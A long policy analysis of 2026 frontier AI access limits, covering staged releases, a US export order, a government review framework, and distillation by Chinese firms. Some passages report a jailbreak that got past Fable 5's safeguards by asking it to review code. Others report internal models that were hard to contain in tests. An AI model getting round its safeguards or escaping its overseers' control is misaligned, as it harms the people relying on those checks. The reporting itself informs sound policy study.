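The table lists the main releases since April that had a restricted stage or a restricted version. It shows the time from the first announced partner access to general sale.

| Release | Approved users | General public | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June | 63 days |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.5 | 7 May | Late April | None (public version came first) |
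| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 June | None |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Planned within days | A few days |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 9 November | None |

The delay in the first row could be counted as longer. Partners had Mythos Preview for some weeks before 7 April, and the shutdown of Fable 5 meant the public had no lasting access to a Mythos-class model until 1 July, 85 days after the announcement. The zeros also slightly understate the delay, since Anthropic lets some customers test a model privately before it launches. Stripe, for example, had already used Fable 5 on a 50-million-line codebase.

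Even so, the wait for a new general-purpose model has shortened since Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September while Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners, and Anthropic repeated this arrangement in November.

The restrictions on the cyber versions have no end date. On 5 December, 242 days after the Glasswing announcement, the public still could not buy Mythos Preview or any of its successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for the restricted version, and the October programme promises its members new models "moving forward". Anthropic evidently expects to keep vetting applicants for some time.

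Vetting has also spread to cheaper models. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model when it announced Mythos Preview, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. By October, security teams had to apply for reduced blocking on Opus 5.5 and even on Sonnet 5.5. There is good reason for these limits, because cheaper models have become more capable at cyber tasks. In the test results that accompany Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the mid-priced Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% without its safeguards on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to approved users in September, scores 61.7%.

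### Have defenders caught up?

Anthropic had said it would release Mythos-level capabilities once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and progress in fixing flaws did not decide when it released Fable 5. It set no target for how many flaws defenders had to fix first, which was probably wise because such a target would have kept the model off the market for a very long time.

By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said then that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. The best public evidence shows few repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to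 the software's maintainers.

About 4% of these 5,083 flaws had a recorded fix. If the repairs began in April, the rate was roughly 30 a month, and clearing the rest at that rate would take more than 13 years. This projection is crude because maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet list as fixed, some reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial, and repairs should speed up as AI writes more of the patches. The count is also a poor guide to how fast a company like Microsoft repairs its own products, because such a company has a large security staff and doesn't depend on volunteers to read its reports.

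For the most important software, defenders may well have needed only weeks, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggested. The long delays are more likely in small open-source projects that a few people maintain in their spare time. Anthropic gave open-source security organisations $4 million in April, and in August it announced $35 million in Claude credits for the same cause. Credits help with writing patches but are less useful to a volunteer who has 40 reports to read after work.

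A published patch also protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can use it to learn where to look on machines that don't have it yet. VulnCheck's figures don't cover installation, so even a large number of published fixes would not prove that hospitals and water companies were safe.

Meanwhile, newer models keep finding more flaws. Mythos 5.2, released ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, another of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, up from 78.3%. A team that had fixed everything Mythos 5.1 found would probably have had to start again. This need not go on forever, because old code has a limited number of flaws and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to check new code before they release it. But nobody yet knows when the backlog will start to shrink.

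Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some evidence on whether attackers would gain much if Anthropic dropped the limits today. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state-sponsored groups and ordinary criminals, and they used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no such misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models.

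Supporters of limits can say this shows that the safeguards worked. Sceptics can reply that attackers managed serious intrusions with models anyone could buy, so holding back the best one made less difference than it seemed. The evidence is too thin to decide between them, since Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of the period and Anthropic could only report what it detected. In one case it reported, an attacker stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Each organisation that a developer vets and approves is another place from which somebody could steal access, which is a reason to expand such programmes slowly.

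### Would biological risks take longer?

Leicht guessed in May that risks from biology, or from AI agents acting on their own, might take "another few weeks" beyond the time needed for risks from hacking. For biology, that estimate already looks too short.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, including many harmless ones. It had tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, which was to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. This ability could help people develop treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

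Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but virology and toxicology remained off-limits. The original block had been so broad that Anthropic could remove much of it by reducing false alarms. An ordinary biologist therefore got most of Fable 5 back sooner than a penetration tester did. This need not contradict the idea that biology takes longer, because the change shows that the filter had improved, not that the world was better prepared for an engineered disease.

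The remaining limits, on biology, will be harder to lift. Software makers can patch millions of machines overnight, but they can't do that for human bodies. Leicht's suggestions for making biological misuse less dangerous include general resilience and screening the manufacture of proteins, which would take governments and companies years. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged biology requests still go to an older model, now Opus 5, five months after the first version launched. Scientists who need more access can apply through a separate verification programme. I expect that programme, or something like it, to outlast the one for cybersecurity.

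### Signs of longer limits

On 30 November, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic announced that it was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks and pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The training delay provisionally ends in January, although Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (quoted in CyberScoop). The release pause, which matters more for access, has no end date.

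Amodei presented both as temporary. He said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay and that he still considered a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Ortutay. He also wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule could lead to a new delay for every generation of models.

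Commercial pressure may not end the pause as quickly as expected. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have assumed that the pause would be short. They may change their minds if OpenAI releases a much better model in February.

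Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

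OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's point is a good one, because if a model might act against its developer's wishes, the developer's own network is an obvious place for it to do damage, and giving outside defenders a head start would not solve that. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

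Keeping models internal would also restrict access more than any limit so far. Glasswing partners could at least use Mythos Preview, but only the developer benefits from an internal model, and other American firms would be shut out along with foreign ones. If the model speeds up research, the gap between the developer and everyone else could grow without any customer seeing it.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a plan by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

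They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

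If the companies did agree on a measure, the effect on customers would depend on whether the limit covered training or only release. A limit on training would hold back the developers too, and a bank in Milan would have the same best model as one in Ohio, though a less capable one than it might otherwise have had. If the limit covered only release, the developers would have stronger models than their customers.

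### What would settle the question

Anthropic's forecast in June that rivals would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months gives us a way to test whether the limits are temporary. That period has just begun and runs until June 2027. If somebody published an equally capable open-weight model in March, criminals could download what Anthropic won't sell them, and the original reason for withholding that level of skill from honest customers would be much weaker. If Anthropic then let ordinary Fable users do what Mythos Preview could do, the limits would have lasted about a year and been temporary in the sense Anthropic promised.

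Anthropic seems more likely to keep some of the limits. The attackers described in its September report used Claude even though open-weight models were already available, presumably because Claude was better or more convenient, so losing access would still hinder them. Anthropic would also not want its own model used in the next major attack. The limits would then shift to the most capable models as new ones came out, while verification became quicker and more routine. A large security firm could handle these requirements more easily than a student.

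The release pause should show sooner whether the limits are temporary. If Anthropic ends it in the first months of 2027 and sells its next model, with a filter, to everyone, the November pause will look like another short delay. The limits will be harder to call temporary if customers are still on Fable 5.2 next summer while the company keeps training stronger models and using them itself.

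## Will the US government keep deciding who may use the models?

Anthropic's November pause was voluntary, and the company can end it at any time. In June, however, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted that order after 18 days, and the White House says it doesn't license AI models. But OpenAI has since limited one release at the government's request and submitted another for review, and officials have reportedly picked some of the organisations that get new models first.

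### From the executive order to the letter

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. In its opening section, he praises the enormous talent of American AI companies and refuses to stifle them with "overly burdensome regulation". The order gave senior officials, including the Treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, 60 days to design a framework for "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, these are models whose hacking ability passes a threshold. Developers would help the government decide whether a model qualified, then share it with officials and selected "trusted partners".

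All of this was voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. The final order rules that out, because it authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on Tuesday 9 June. The US government had already helped to test Fable's safeguards, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

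Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell from a billing address whether a customer in Boston was American or French. Checking citizenship is even harder with API customers, since their requests come from software whose users Anthropic may never see. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies that use a model in their internal tools would face the same problem with their own foreign staff.

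### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Commerce gave no details of its security concern in the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given publicly by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. By Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a way past Fable's safeguards. The officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

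The partner was Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. That makes the warning harder to dismiss as a competitor's trick, although Amazon also develops its own AI.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. The company argued that if the government held every developer to this standard, nobody could release a new frontier model.

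By 30 June Anthropic had reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to stop attackers, who could have used a model that was still on sale. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But even if the tests were accurate, the government's worry could be reasonable, because someone who gets past Fable's filter on a harmless task may learn how to get past it on a harmful one, and Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to sell without a filter. Commerce didn't make this argument in its letter, and at first officials gave Anthropic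 only verbal evidence.

### How the controls came off

The two sides negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department's letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, listed the organisations in an annex and also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

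The version with fewer safeguards came back first because it went to a short list of known users. An Indian engineer at an American company on that list could use Mythos 5 again while foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for access. By then, access depended less on a user's nationality than on whether the US government had approved the user's employer.

Commerce lifted the rest on 30 June. Engadget cites a Financial Times report that Lutnick did so because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks "proactively". Anthropic had trained the new filter described earlier, and it also promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards. It would send staff to work alongside the testers, warn agencies about serious jailbreaks and set aside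 a significant amount of computing power for government research.

Anthropic says this built on nearly two years of cooperation, and the company might have agreed to much of this anyway. But it negotiated while its best product was off the market, so it was in a poor position to refuse.

### How export law reaches a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods, so emailing a file can count as an export.

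Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. If a Brazilian researcher on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, her employer has exported it to Brazil and may need a licence. The rule doesn't count American citizens or permanent residents as foreigners. This rule is how the June order could apply to foreigners in California.

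A company can usually look up whether it needs a licence, but the regulations let the bureau tell one company, privately and in writing, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It binds the company without a new published rule because the existing rules already authorise it, and the bureau doesn't have to invite public comments first. Technically, Lutnick had required a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 rather than banning them from using it, but Anthropic had no licence.

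Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers who might be involved in weapons programmes, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered nearly all non-Americans.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited and finds the first an odd choice. That provision covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Commerce also applied it to foreigners from Denmark and Japan. The department did not explain which military-intelligence use it had in mind. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security,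 a description that seems to fit a frontier model better.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce can rely on either provision only if Anthropic was exporting something. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, so Rozenshtein considers whether the export could be the model's weights, its answers or the use of it.

The weights are the easiest to defend as controlled technology, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, and might bar some of the people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

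A legal theory that treats the model's answers as exports would cover customers' use of the model. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for somebody abroad, that answer might therefore be an export. It is much harder to argue that a spreadsheet formula written for a Danish accountant is one. To justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

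The June order best fits the theory that any use of the model is an export, which is the weakest theory legally. The bureau said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review compares the models with ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source. By the same reasoning, a conversation with Claude probably shouldn't count as a deemed export just because a customer might use it to distil the model.

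Distillation is still the government's best argument. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers distil its models, which would make it awkward for the company to argue in court that people who use its models receive none of its technology.

Anthropic could also invoke an exception for widely disseminated software, an argument Harvard Law Review considers plausible. I find it less convincing for a hosted model, because if letting people use Fable 5 doesn't release the model to them, it probably doesn't publish the model to the world either.

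The best clue about current law may be the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on remote use of American chips mentioned earlier, which the House passed in January. Rozenshtein reads it as a sign that lawmakers thought export law didn't already cover remote access. Other statutes have their own problems. For example, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia extend to some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

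Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

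Rozenshtein called the legal framework for the order "facially plausible" and the Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". These judgements are compatible because Commerce clearly has the power to send a company a letter about its exports, but no court has settled whether a chat with a hosted model counts as an export.

### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

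OpenAI agreed, but Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as O'Brien reported. CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions.

On 7 July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general sale two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given it the "green light". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July quotes a White House official objecting to the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to the June executive order and said release decisions were entirely up to the companies. That is a fair account of the order, and OpenAI could legally have ignored the request, but it had just seen Commerce take its main competitor's best models off the market.

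On 17 July CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials were now choosing which companies could use the newest models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly chosen the members of their own partner programmes. Constantin writes that a programme called Gold Eagle now required them to get government approval for their lists. Quartz (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse with authority over who gets access. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

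The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury secretary, to coordinate the repair of software flaws. It would keep organisations from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws were real and decide which patches should go out first. Officials doing that work would have useful opinions about which power company most needs a new model, but they wouldn't need a veto over who gets one. If CNBC's sources were right, the government had taken on a much larger role than coordinating repairs.

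Foreign governments had good reason to worry about who would be on the lists, since Washington was reportedly already choosing among its NATO allies. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had met in Évian the week after the Fable shutdown. They talked a good deal about "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). But they also knew they couldn't ignore the best models.

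### The August framework

The White House presented its finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to it but that the administration would not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people at the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited on 4 August.

A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though the framework doesn't clearly define either. The government can review it for 30 days before release. During that time the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Several officials take part in the review, so no single office is responsible. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

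Open-weight models are exempt from the review. The exemption makes the review easier to accept for people who fear that Washington will restrict open models, but it is strange as a security measure. Review before release would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. The best American models are closed, so the exemption makes little difference now, but it would matter a great deal if an American company published the weights of an equally capable model.

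The framework also leaves foreign customers unsure whether they may use the models. Axios could not establish who counts as a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could be one. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

### The autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the new arrangement. It was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He had disliked the June procedure but called this one productive.

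OpenAI planned to make paying customers wait only a few days for Astra, compared with 13 days for GPT-5.6, which it had rated as less dangerous. The government may have relaxed its control, or the delay may only have moved to before the announcement. If officials review a model for up to 30 days before its developer announces it, customers don't see that part of the wait, so they can't know whether Astra would have been ready in early August.

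Nothing like the June order interrupted the launches of Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's June promise to give the government early access would have applied to them if they materially advanced the frontier.

### The rules in December 2026

A foreign customer can now buy Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra without an American export licence, unless another restriction applies. The control list has no entry for the weights of frontier models, because in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have added one. The framework remains voluntary, but Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on any developer at any time by sending it an "is informed" letter.

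The newest binding rule covers hardware. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Commerce regulated remote use by controlling the chips in the data centre, so it apparently didn't need to claim that using them from abroad was an export. Developers can read this rule and plan for it, which Anthropic could not do in June.

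### An improvisation or a precedent?

The June order was arguably a mistake that Washington corrected quickly. Commerce relied partly on a provision written for a few hostile countries and applied it to the whole world. The order cut off allies while another part of the government was trying to sell them complete packages of American AI. Axios pointed out this conflict within days in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A long ban would also have damaged confidence in the American AI industry, as Rozenshtein observed. Commerce backed down in less than three weeks and has not repeated the order.

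There is little public evidence for the claim, sometimes made by people who take this view, that pressure from industry got the controls lifted. A large technology company had first raised the alarm. The documented reasons for lifting the controls are Anthropic's new filter and its promises. The government therefore got something from the episode and may conclude that the method works.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order changed what "voluntary" means, and that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat any request from the White House as a threat. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, points out that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the letter. It also worries that officials could use a secret framework to play favourites, for example by naming the Republican National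 Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders can't rule it out while the list is secret.

The timing of OpenAI's decision doesn't prove that it acted out of fear. The company was already working with the government, and it may have wanted to avoid blame if criminals misused its model. Washington also had informal influence before June. In the spring, it blocked an expansion of Glasswing without an export order. The later order probably increased that influence a lot.

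Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports this. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in February the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified work one day after the government acted against Anthropic. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later celebrated the June order as proof the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The administration reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities, which makes it harder to believe that security was the only motive.

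The courts have given Anthropic only partial protection. A federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld the main one in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Government lawyers could make much the same argument about any hosted model.

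Even so, the Pentagon's leverage is limited. Anthropic lost military business and still multiplied its revenue this year, because most of its customers are private companies. An export order is far more powerful because it can stop sales to all of them overnight. A hosted model can be cut off at its developer's servers, and Anthropic needed less than seven hours to shut Fable 5 down. R Street's argument that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint is therefore a weaker objection to controls on hosted models, though it is a strong one to controls on software that people can copy.

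The government's review of new models looks likely to last, whereas the blanket ban on foreigners seems to have been improvised. Since June, the government has written the review into a framework, which the leading companies have accepted, and has not tried again to restrict ordinary customers' access by nationality. For a bank in Milan, this probably means that new models will arrive a few weeks later than they could have, but at the same time as for American customers. The bank also faces a small risk that the US government will cut off its access without warning.

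### What would settle the question

A published rule would be the clearest sign that Washington wants lasting control over who may use the models. Just Security notes that broader public restrictions often follow "is informed" letters, and the November chip rule shows that the bureau can still write such a rule. If the bureau added access to hosted models to the regulations, foreign customers would at least know which models and countries were affected, and developers could challenge the rule in court. Publishing the August framework would be a smaller step, but it would show how much discretion officials have kept.

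Congress could settle more than Commerce can. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. Such a law might make official interventions more common, because nobody could dispute the government's authority, but also more predictable. Altman told Axios in September that he had expected Congress to produce a basic framework after he testified in 2023, but it still hadn't.

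A second order would also help explain the June one. If Commerce acted against OpenAI or Google over a similar jailbreak, the June order would look like the start of a general policy. If it acted against Anthropic again and left comparable models alone, the quarrel with that company would be the better explanation.

The most direct test of the voluntary framework would be a company's refusal. If Google declined a request to delay a new Gemini model, sold it worldwide on the planned date and faced no consequences, the White House's account of its powers would be much easier to believe. So far the leading developers have gone along with the framework, and OpenAI accepted the one public request for a delay.

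## Can copying be stopped without shutting out ordinary customers?

Developers can restrict customers who may be copying their models without a government order. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to stop Chinese competitors from training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Some of their countermeasures change technical details that only programmers notice, while others limit who may open an account or resell access. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described a trade-off for AI companies between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to get. Distillation makes this trade-off unusually hard to manage, because the copier pays for the service and asks many of the same questions as an honest customer.

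### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer records a strong "teacher" model's responses to a large set of prompts and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that the leading American developers belong to, distinguishes authorised distillation from the adversarial kind, which uses the same technique without the agreement of the teacher's owner.

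A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives a probability to every token it knows. Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The cheetah is very..." and gives "fast" a probability of 70%, "quick" 20% and "agile" 10%. A student at the start of its training gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, training adjusts the student to reduce this quantity:

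loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for the token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The student's loss in the example is 0.89. The lowest possible value is 0.80, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's exactly. (Hinton and his colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities, so that the student would learn more from the teacher's less likely choices.)

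This version requires the teacher's probabilities, and a customer who uses a model through an API usually sees only the tokens that the teacher picked. The distiller then has to train on those:

loss = −Σ log q(y), summed over the tokens y in the teacher's answer

If the teacher picked "fast", the student's loss on that token is 0.69. Training makes the student more likely to write "fast" but doesn't teach it that "quick" was also reasonable. The teacher will pick "quick" about a fifth of the time, so the two objectives agree on average over many sampled answers. A distiller can therefore make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more answers, which is one reason to hold millions of exchanges with a model.

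The teacher model can also help train another model without supplying answers for it to imitate. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria so the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives a student model very little to imitate. The reasoning trace behind it may run to thousands of tokens and include false starts and checks. A student trained on the trace can learn a way of working that also helps with other problems.

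Anthropic found that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anthropic also found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, blocking only dangerous questions won't solve the problem.

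Developers object to copying mainly for commercial and safety reasons. First, a competitor can get a model's skills for a fraction of what they cost to develop, then sell a similar model cheaply or give it away. Second, the classifiers and training that stop Claude from helping with an attack don't transfer to a model trained on its outputs, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says companies have released distilled models without equally strong safeguards.

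The safety objection is a little weaker than it sounds when the student is an open-weight model, because users could train away Claude's safeguards even if they were copied perfectly. The main safety objection to an open-weight copy is that it makes the skills available to everyone, which would also be true if Moonshot had developed them on its own. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they lock in new restrictions on models.

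### The alleged campaigns

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses and request metadata, and that some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, the third company. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

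By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three. Its figures cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
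| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None reported | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given | |
| SenseTime | None reported | No total given | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also used some of these exchanges to serve their own customers, secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and passing off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Its customers thought they were using Kimi and did not know that an American company was receiving their data.

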